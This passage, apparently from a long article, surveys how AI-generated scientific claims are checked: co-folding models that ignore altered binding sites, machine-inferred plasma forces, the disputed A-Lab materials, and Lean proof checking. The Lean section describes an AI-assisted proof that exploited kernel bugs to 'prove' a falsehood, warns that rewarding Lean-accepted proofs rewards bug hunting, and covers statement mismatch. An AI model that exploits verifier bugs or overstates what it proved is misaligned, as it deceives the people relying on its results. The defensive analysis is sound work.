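Researchers can also test whether a model relies on physics or on resemblance to familiar cases by changing one of those cases so that physics requires a different answer. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division. CDK2 binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged end in place.

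The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and gave the altered sequences to four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the main attractions to ATP. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the site. A third used amino acids that differed as much as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

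With glycine, all four models placed ATP much as before. With phenylalanine, some moved it partway out, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the filled site. In the third version, ATP again stayed in the original site. Several predicted structures contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

Masters and colleagues simulated the movements of the atoms to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. The estimated probability was 61% for the original site, 42% with glycine, and zero in the other two versions. The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP might well remain there, but the other two results are much stronger evidence.

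The simulations also show that a model can change its prediction and still be wrong. In another test, Masters and colleagues attached more and more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, making it bulkier and less able to bind to its protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its site after the first methyl group, which they count in its favor. But in their simulation, the sugar still had an 81% chance of being bound after the first methyl group, and the chance fell to 6% only after the second. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, and Boltz-1 left it near the original site even when it was fully methylated.

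All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorized it. But three behaved the same way with a drug-like molecule bound to the protein MEK1, which none had in its training data. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When its confidence was above 80, it placed the molecule within 2 Å of the experimental position in 78% of cases with the original site and in 42–52% with the altered ones. Roughly half to two-thirds of the correct placements therefore remained after the site was destroyed. The proportion of unchanged placements hardly depended on the model's confidence, so high confidence gave little warning of the problem.

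The likely reason is that most of the models' input stays the same. Before predicting a structure, the models usually search databases for related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein. Replacing 11 of about 300 amino acids barely affects which relatives the search finds, so most of the predicted structure stays the same too.

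In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made much larger changes. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins after 40% of the sequence had changed. With 20% changed, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

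Proteins similar to AlphaFold 3's training data behaved no differently from the others, which suggests that memorization of particular proteins is not the whole explanation. ESMFold, a model that does not search for related proteins, changed its predictions much sooner, but nobody knows whether its new structures were right. For most of the 200 proteins, the researchers had no experimental result to check against, so they compared each prediction only with the same model's prediction for the original sequence. Their most convincing evidence comes from 15 other proteins. Earlier experiments had identified changes that make these proteins adopt a different fold, but AlphaFold 3 mostly predicted the old one.

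### Newer models

Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, has the same weakness in at least some tests. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predicted structural changes with those that experimenters measured after replacing single amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 were about equally poor at predicting how much the structure would change, particularly for the most disruptive replacements.

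*Pearl* (2025), which presents a co-folding model of the same name, describes a natural version of the altered-site test. A molecule that blocks an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus binds in a part of the site that neither Pearl nor Boltz-2 had encountered in training. Both models instead placed it where molecules in their training data bind. An experiment had shown the true position, so the evidence for the error does not depend on a simulation or on chemists' expectations.

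But these models have probably learned some physics. Boltz-2 builds a structure from random noise in many small steps, and different noise can give a different shape. To explore the rarer shapes, Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, repeatedly changed part of the noise and favored results that had come up less often, then corrected the statistics for that preference. For the protein EF-Tu, the model's shapes varied in much the same way as real crystal structures do. One shape, a half-open form, was far from anything in the training data. Overall, though, the model gave too much weight to shapes that resembled known crystals. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned physics and memorized examples.

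In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2026) argue for building known laws into such systems, partly because co-folding models tend to defy physics and chemistry. Results from CASP16 give this some support, since the most successful groups on antibodies and RNA combined deep learning with older physics-based methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that, for antibodies, it is unclear how much of the success came from the physics-based methods.

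A model can be useful without having learned the physics. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier work in which researchers searched for new drug-like molecules using either AlphaFold 2's predictions or experimental structures. The two approaches found about the same number of molecules, of about the same quality, although studies of known complexes had suggested that the predictions were less suitable. The altered-site results matter most to someone who wants to know what a mutation will do, because the models respond badly to that kind of change.

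### From protein structures to laws of nature

CASP works because laboratories keep determining new structures, about 1,300 over its first sixteen rounds, and assessors can score predictions against all of them in much the same way. With so many cases, scientists can learn how often a model fails, what it fails on, and whether its stated confidence is justified. Even distinguishing a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% takes several dozen cases, and physicists will not get that many new fundamental laws to check in the foreseeable future.

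A single experiment also reveals most of a protein's structure, so it nearly settles whether the prediction was right, whereas an experiment on a universal law tests it only under particular conditions. A wrong protein prediction mostly harms work on that protein, but an error in a law affects every calculation that uses it.

The imagined superconductor formula resembles the protein case more than a new theory of gravity would, because every new material provides another test. Laboratories could agree to withhold the transition temperatures they are about to publish, have the system predict them, and let outsiders score the results. After a hundred materials, the physicists would know the formula's typical error and which families of materials it gets wrong. As with binding sites, they would need to report results separately for materials unlike any already known, or the average could hide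 failures on the most interesting ones.

AlphaFold also differs from the superconductor system in that it predicts structures without stating any law. To learn how a change affects its prediction, researchers have to alter the input and run it again, one protein at a time. With a one-line formula, physicists can see how each quantity affects the answer and work out what the formula implies for any change. For example, they could test it on two mercury samples with different mixes of isotopes. Raising the average atomic mass from 199.5 to 203.4 lowers the transition temperature from about 4.185 to 4.146 kelvin. A formula could miss this difference of about 1% and still fit every material in the literature fairly well. If the three measurable properties it uses are the same for both samples, it must give the same temperature for both, and the physicists would know that it leaves something out.

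## Laboratory tests of physics proposed by machines

A proposal about new physics usually needs its own experiment, whereas biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one that a laboratory was going to determine anyway. Physicists also have to work out what the results of the experiment mean. They have now done both for a few proposals that came from machines.

### Forces between dust particles

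A dusty plasma is an ionized gas with charged dust floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. In the laboratory version, tiny plastic spheres hover above an electrode. The spheres pick up negative charge, so they repel one another. But ions streaming down past them create a positively charged wake just below each sphere. Physicists knew roughly how the wakes should affect the forces between spheres but had no precise law.

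Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, inferred the forces from the spheres' movements. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025. At Emory University, the researchers tracked between 9 and 18 spheres in each of five experiments, with a magnet that kept the spheres circulating so that they passed one another at many distances. They assumed that the horizontal acceleration of sphere $i$ has three parts:

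$$a_i=\sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}+f_i^{\text{env}}-\gamma_i v_i.$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the force from sphere $j$, $f_i^{\text{env}}$ is the force from the surroundings, and $\gamma_i v_i$ is the gas drag on a sphere moving at velocity $v_i$, all per unit mass.

A separate small neural network with restricted inputs represents each part. The drag network gets only a label for the sphere's size. The network for the surroundings also gets the sphere's position. The network for forces between spheres gets the horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights and their size labels, but not where in the chamber they are. The researchers did not know the individual masses, but heavier spheres float lower, so they used each sphere's average height as its label. The team needed more than a year of weekly meetings to find the right structure, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New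 Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025).

The forces were strongly one-sided. When one of two nearly identical spheres was 0.15 mm higher than the other, the lower sphere repelled the upper one up to twice as strongly as the upper one repelled it. At 0.3 mm, the upper sphere attracted the lower one, because the wake below the upper sphere pulled on it. Some physicists had expected such forces, but nobody had measured them so precisely.

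The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in acceleration on stretches of motion that the researchers had kept out of the training data. But Yu and colleagues point out that this tests only the sum of the three parts. The model could overestimate the drag if an error in the force from the surroundings cancelled out the difference. The researchers therefore estimated each sphere's mass in two ways, using different parts of the model.

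One estimate of mass uses the forces between spheres. Two spheres at the same height exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the heavier one accelerates less, and the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses, which was 2.6 for one pair. The other estimate uses drag. In a thin gas, $\gamma$ is inversely proportional to a sphere's diameter. A sphere 2.6 times as heavy as another of the same material is 1.38 times as wide, so its $\gamma$ should be 27% smaller. The two estimates agreed closely in all five experiments, which would be unlikely if the model had divided the acceleration wrongly. They are not fully independent, though, because the researchers trained the networks together on the same recordings, and a systematic error in tracking the spheres could affect both.

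The model also contradicted two common assumptions. The first, from the standard theory, is that a sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to its mass to the power 1/3. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. At 0.80, doubling a sphere's diameter would multiply its charge by about five instead of two. The second is that the distance over which the plasma weakens the force between two spheres depends only on the plasma. In the fits, it varied almost threefold with the spheres' size. Yu and colleagues think the wakes may explain much of that variation. The researchers cannot explain how charge varied with mass, because the obvious cause, collisions between ions and gas atoms, should push the power below 1/3.

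The Emory team checked whether the method itself had produced these results by running the same analysis on simulated spheres that obeyed the standard assumptions. The analysis recovered the simulated masses and charges well, so the deviations in the real data are probably real. The exact law is less certain. Yu's earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, gave a single power of 0.74, while the range reported later depends on pressure. The five experiments covered only three pressures, from 0.75 to 1.2 pascals. A good next test would be for the Emory team to publish a prediction for a pressure outside those limits, and for another laboratory then to measure the charges. Yu and Burton have also shown that the model fails when the force between two spheres depends on others nearby.

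The physicists could run all these checks because they built the model from parts that correspond to physical quantities. They do not know what the individual numbers inside the networks mean, but they can plot the force against distance and compare the curve with a formula.

### An optics experiment designed by software

Machines have also designed experiments. PyTheus, a program from Mario Krenn's group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, searches for arrangements of optical equipment that produce a chosen quantum state. One of its designs entangles two photons that have never interacted, so measurements on them agree more often than any classical explanation allows.

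Physicists could already entangle independent photons by entanglement swapping, which they first observed in 1998. They prepare two entangled pairs and make a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two photons entangled. Physicists had long believed that entangling independent photons required both entanglement prepared in advance and a joint measurement of that kind. The design proposed by the PyTheus software uses neither. Wang, Hou and colleagues built it in Nanjing and found that it worked (*Entangling independent particles by path identity*, 2024).

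The design has four light sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons that are not entangled. The equipment guides the photons along four paths, and each path can carry a photon from either of two sources. Two different sources can fire together in six ways, but only two of these put one photon in every path: sources 1 and 2 fire, or sources 3 and 4 do. If sources 1 and 2 fire, the photons on the outer paths both have vertical polarization (V). If 3 and 4 fire, both have horizontal polarization (H). Nothing in the apparatus reveals which pair of sources fired, so quantum mechanics requires physicists to add the two possibilities. Whenever the detectors register a photon in each path, the outer photons are in the entangled state

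$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|HH\rangle+|VV\rangle\right).$$

The experimenters measured the polarizations at several angles and combined the results into a number that cannot exceed 2 in any classical theory. They got 2.27 ± 0.08. The state they produced had an 87% overlap with the ideal one. In a second version they ignored one of the two inner photons, which entanglement swapping does not allow. The overlap fell to 61%, which was still about ten standard deviations above the 50% threshold for showing entanglement.

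This proposal was easy to verify because accepted theory already implied the result, and anyone who knows quantum optics can follow the argument once they see the design. If the experiment had failed, physicists would have suspected the apparatus before quantum mechanics. The result was surprising because people had assumed the theory ruled it out, as with the gluon formula. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) describes ways PyTheus has since found to create more complex entanglement on the same principle.

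### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

Wang and colleagues knew what they had built, but in materials science it can be hard to tell what a sample is, and an automated laboratory may misidentify it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which uses robots to mix and heat powders and software to choose the recipes and interpret the results. By the original count, which Malone repeats, the A-Lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days and made 41 new materials.

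The software identifies a sample by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the powder and form peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compares the pattern with simulated patterns of candidate compounds and estimates what the powder contains. A second program then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The laboratory recorded a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

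Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
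| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The problem of order came from the way computers predict materials. The database used to choose the targets gives each kind of atom its own fixed positions, because the calculations cannot handle a position that magnesium occupies in some parts of a crystal and nickel in others. Real crystals often mix atoms this way. Many of the supposedly new materials were therefore ordered versions of known disordered ones, which the laboratory had probably made instead.

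Sometimes the measurements contradicted the claim. One target, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, differs from a compound reported in 1995 only in that its magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered. That ordering should raise one X-ray peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. The measured peak was far lower than predicted.

For other targets, the measurements could not show whether the predicted compound had been made. One predicted compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen has almost exactly the same X-ray pattern as a disordered one that chemists described in the 1980s, because tin and antimony, neighbors in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must show that no known compound, or mixture of known compounds, explains the data equally well.

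In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues replied that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had also reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the reanalysis. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets in 353 experiments.

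This settles the question of novelty but not the whole dispute, because Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that standard, the laboratory made most of its targets, which is useful but much less than the original paper seemed to claim. The correction appeared more than two years after the 17 days of experiments.

The laboratory never made one predicted compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, and instead kept producing a familiar one that the calculations had wrongly marked as very unstable. This clear failure exposed an error in the database. Mistaken reports of success were harder to notice because the targets and the software that identified them both relied on the database's ordered structures.

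The imagined superconductor formula could get false credit in the same way. Suppose an automated laboratory tries to make a predicted material and measures a transition temperature that matches the formula. If the powder is really a different compound, the measurement doesn't test the formula's prediction for the intended one. The physicists should have another group identify the sample before they count the result, preferably with a method that also measures its chemical composition.

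### Unusual collisions

Particle physicists use machine learning to look for effects that nobody has predicted, but they do not rely on it for the final decision. In an anomaly search, a network learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags collisions that differ. A flag proves little, because a detector fault or a rare but known process can also trigger one.

The physicists therefore use the flags only to select collisions for an ordinary statistical test. For example, they use the energies and directions of two outgoing particles to calculate the mass of a single particle that could have decayed into them. A new particle would produce a bump at one mass, whereas known processes usually give a smooth curve. In a 2024 search at the ATLAS experiment, physicists trained a network to compress and reconstruct collision data, then selected the collisions it reconstructed worst. They looked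 for bumps in nine types of mass distribution, and Malone reports that they found no significant deviation. Physicists at the CMS experiment later combined several methods of flagging collisions and also found no significant excess.

With this division of labor, a poor network mostly makes the search less sensitive. It can still create a false bump if its scores depend on mass, because selecting the strangest collisions then favors some masses over others. Physicists test for this by applying the same selection to simulated collisions that contain no new particle. They also fix the selection in advance and correct for the look-elsewhere effect. Caterina Doglioni, a physicist on ATLAS, told Malone that large review committees "check basically everything that goes on".

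These precautions seem sensible, and the A-Lab could have used similar ones, since its evidence included the network's analysis of the pattern. But no anomaly search has yet found a new particle, so physicists have not had to decide whether to accept one that a network helped find.

### Quantum gravity, without a laboratory

For some theories, physicists have no decisive experiment. To observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, they would need an accelerator about $10^{15}$ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, according to 虎嗅网. Built with the collider's present technology, such an accelerator would have a radius of hundreds of light-years.

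In November 2026, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Chandrasekaran proposed a theory whose predictions are far from being measurable. One result is a small correction to the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, which matches a correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method. The match supports the calculation, but it cannot single out the right theory, because any theory that reduces to general relativity at large scales should give the same correction.

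No one can measure the correction either. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it changes the entropy by less than one part in $10^{74}$. Even the main term cannot be measured, because such a black hole would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, and the much warmer background radiation of the universe would hide its glow.

*AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026), a report in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, describes disagreement over the value of an AI-assisted paper on quantum gravity. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objects that the paper overlaps with earlier work and makes no new testable prediction. The mathematician Peter Woit sees no substantial progress in the paper. The theorist Nirmalya Kajuri sees some, but says that a similar paper would probably have attracted less attention before the rise of AI.

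Without experiments, physicists have to rely on reading and argument, and some already leave part of the reading to machines. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger complains that nobody has time to read papers anymore and describes skimming the paper the post covers, then discussing it with Claude. The blogger concludes that important issues remain open.

Computer-checked proofs would not show which theory is correct, because two theories with different axioms could both pass. Daniel Harlow of MIT said that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for the correct theory of quantum gravity, and that it isn't clear what the rules for one would be, 虎嗅网 reports. Andreas Karch said that the field lacks experiments, not ideas. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard thinks physics' lag behind mathematics is temporary. He expects AI to write whole papers independently by the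 summer of 2027, and a year later to do work that physicists can no longer understand.

Oppenheim expects more false alarms and wants researchers to publish the known obstacles to each approach, so that others can quickly see which ones a new proposal doesn't address. Like his three quick checks, these lists can only rule theories out, and an AI system might eventually produce many theories that overcome every listed obstacle.

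Some physicists hope to get partial evidence from smaller experiments, in which they would place two tiny masses close together and see whether gravity alone can entangle them. Entanglement would be strong evidence against theories in which gravity is purely classical. But most quantum theories of gravity predict the same entanglement, so observing it would rule out few of the candidates.

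## Machine-checked proofs and the Yang–Mills case

Even if no laboratory can test a theory, a computer can check whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions. A proof checker tests every step of a proof written in a formal language equally strictly, even in a proof of 17 million lines. It would also have exposed the gaps that Mogni found in the November paper on quantum gravity. A proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, so Chandrasekaran would have had to prove that the sums over states converge or list their convergence as an assumption.

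OpenAI and Anthropic both used the proof checker Lean for large proofs in 2026. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and every other number is the successor of the one before it. If $S(n)$ is the successor of $n$, two rules define addition:

$$m+0=m,\qquad m+S(n)=S(m+n).$$

The first rule gives $n+0=n$ immediately, but $0+n=n$ needs a proof. When $n$ is 0, the first rule gives $0+0=0$. If $0+n=n$ holds for some number $n$, the second rule gives $0+S(n)=S(0+n)=S(n)$, so the equation also holds for the next number. By induction, it holds for every natural number.

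To have Lean check this, a user writes the statement that $0+n=n$ for every natural number $n$, followed by a proof. Every part of a proof has a type that specifies what it proves. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying it to a proof of A gives a result of type B, but if someone applies it to a proof of something else, the types don't match and Lean rejects it. Lean works out the type of the whole proof in this way and accepts the theorem only if that type agrees with the statement.

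Nobody writes millions of lines at this level of detail. People and AI systems use tactics, which are small programs that search for the elementary steps. A tactic may contain mistakes, but these do not threaten the result, according to the official *Lean Language Reference*, because a separate program called the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the programmer ammkrn describes the kernel as small enough for other people to write their own version. Users can then check a proof with a program that shares no code with Lean. They still have to trust Lean's logic, the computer, and the software that translated the checker's code into a runnable program.

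A proof may also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Propositional extensionality | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| Quotient soundness | Treating objects as equal once one has grouped them as equivalent |
| Choice | Picking a member of any collection that is not empty |

Users can add further axioms, including false ones, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean then records as an axiom. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* counts a proof as complete only if that list contains nothing beyond the standard three. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) addresses whether those three are safe by citing earlier work by Werner and Carneiro, who showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if ordinary set theory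 with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" is too. These cardinals are sets too large for the ordinary axioms to prove that they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in this extended set theory.

None of the three axioms is about nature, so a derivation that relies on Newton's law of gravitation has to include that law as an assumption.

### Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had none. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, uses this release as an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask before believing that a Lean project proves a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote it:

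1. Does the statement in Lean match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard had no reason to expect the OpenAI papers to fail, but he noted in November that many had not yet gone through all the tests.

The kernel cannot settle the first question. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still compiles it, because the two lines only state the claim and do not prove it.

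An expert would notice that mistake at once. But understanding a statement also requires reading the definitions of its terms, which can be very long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's software proved it. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This reasoning doesn't apply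 to mistakes that make a statement easier to prove.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader could wrongly assume that Lean had checked every theorem that comes with code.

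Compiling a formal proof can take more computing power than most people have. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, by Anthropic's count. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

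The third question arises because Lean lets users redefine almost anything, including the notation, so code can display a famous theorem and prove something else. To guard against this, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that the AI system cannot edit. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, runs the result through the kernel, and confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the file.

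A small survey, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, gives an idea of which of the four questions cause the most trouble. It applies them to the 26 Lean files behind that website, which an AI model writes. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an additional standard axiom because Lean had changed. But in thirteen places, the website had claimed more than its files prove.

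### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker.

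The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled certain definitions that refer to themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simplified version of such a definition. If none of the original's components used a parameter, that parameter disappeared from the simplified version before the kernel had checked it. An expression of the wrong type could therefore go undetected in the parameter, and someone could use it to derive a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have "proved" either the Collatz conjecture or its negation.

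Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built so that the unchecked expression was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the proof had passed a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the trick worked even through comparator.

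AI systems helped find more bugs like this. Six days before that fix, the developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with internal models. One of the false proofs also passed nanoda. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they would hardly ever affect an honest proof.

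Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the rival proof checker Isabelle, argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, also doubted the value of second checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this doubt. Selsam had by then found several other mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

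A second checker protects much better against accidents than against a search for weaknesses. If two checkers each miss one faulty proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both will miss about one in a million. But the Collatz proof's construction fitted two bugs, so it did not hit them both by accident. Similarly, a program that searches through enough formulas can find one that fits the data by luck. If developers train an AI system by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, they also reward it for finding bugs in Lean.

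The developers responded by making such a search harder. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a consistency proof, which shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The official kernel checked that proof. This is slightly circular but hardly worrying, since an exploit would have to go unnoticed in a proof whose main idea people have written up and can read. The software that runs con-leche could still contain bugs, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language.

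Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the current way of using additional kernels will not work for the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines. For smaller proofs, a physicist who is told that all the kernels agree has little reason to doubt that the formal theorem follows from its axioms.

### Statement mismatch

Even a perfect kernel would not detect statement mismatch, in which someone correctly proves a formal theorem that is not the claim they announced.

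Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, gives a simple example. For even $n$ of at least 6, this means that $p+q=n$ for some odd primes $p$ and $q$. Rewriting the equation as $p+q-n=0$ changes its meaning in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero because they cannot be negative. For example, $5-7$ equals 0. The table shows what happens if both primes are 3.

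| $n$ | $3+3-n$ in ordinary arithmetic | $3+3-n$ for natural numbers in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

The primes 3 and 3 satisfy the careless version for every $n$ from 6 upward, so it has a very short proof. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran this proof through the online version of comparator, and it passed all six kernel checks. An independent calculation then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it added up to the right number only for 6.

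The kernels worked correctly. In Lean, $p+q-n=0$ means only that $p+q$ is at most $n$, and 3 + 3 is indeed at most 20. To repair the statement, one can restore $p+q=n$, or keep the subtraction, which rules out sums that are too large, and also require that $n-(p+q)=0$, which rules out sums that are too small.

Karazoupis planted this error deliberately in a statement that a reader can take in at a glance. Physicists could make similar mistakes by accident, because Mathlib also gives a value to expressions that have none in ordinary mathematics. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does an integral that diverges. In the Rayleigh–Jeans law, the total energy per unit volume in a hot cavity is

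$$\int_0^\infty \frac{8\pi\nu^2kT}{c^3}\,d\nu,$$

which is infinite. Written in Lean in the obvious way, the same expression equals 0. One could therefore prove in Lean that classical physics gives the cavity a finite energy, and even that it contains less than a joule. To avoid this, the statement has to include a separate requirement that the integral converges. Infinite sums, like those in Chandrasekaran's theory, need the same requirement.

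After reading the statement, people can also test it as they would test software. Both take far less work than reading the proof. They can try the statement on particular cases, as Karazoupis did with 20. They can also try to prove something that ought to be false. Two odd primes never add up to an odd number, yet the careless version of Goldbach's conjecture holds for $n=7$ too, because $3+3-7$ is also 0 in Lean. Finally, two people can write the statement separately and ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent.

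A formal proof could therefore help the physicists with the thousand-page derivation of the superconductor formula. If the system rewrote the derivation in Lean, the specialists could accept the theorem without understanding the unfamiliar definition that stopped them, as long as it appeared only inside the proof. Anyone can likewise check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without knowing how they were found. If the definition appeared in the theorem's statement, the specialists would still have to understand it to know what the system had proved.

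The physicists might also want to use the written derivation, which a Lean proof would not verify. AI systems now often translate written mathematics into Lean, and the translation can differ from the original. OpenAI produced a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs do not correspond. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve.

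This second result is about what a program can do for every possible text, and mathematicians agree on the meaning of particular theorems all the time. The first point matters more in practice. If the formal statement is right, a Lean proof establishes it even if the written proof is wrong. But a physicist who learns a method from the written proof and applies it to another problem may be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

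### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a kind of theory that turned out to describe every known force except gravity. Physicists have used it very successfully for decades. To show that the theory exists, someone must define it exactly, without approximations, and prove that the definition makes sense. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a physicist's blog post (4gravitons, 2026), explains that few people worked on this because most physicists did not know enough mathematics, most mathematicians did not know enough physics, and the problem seemed too hard to build a career on.

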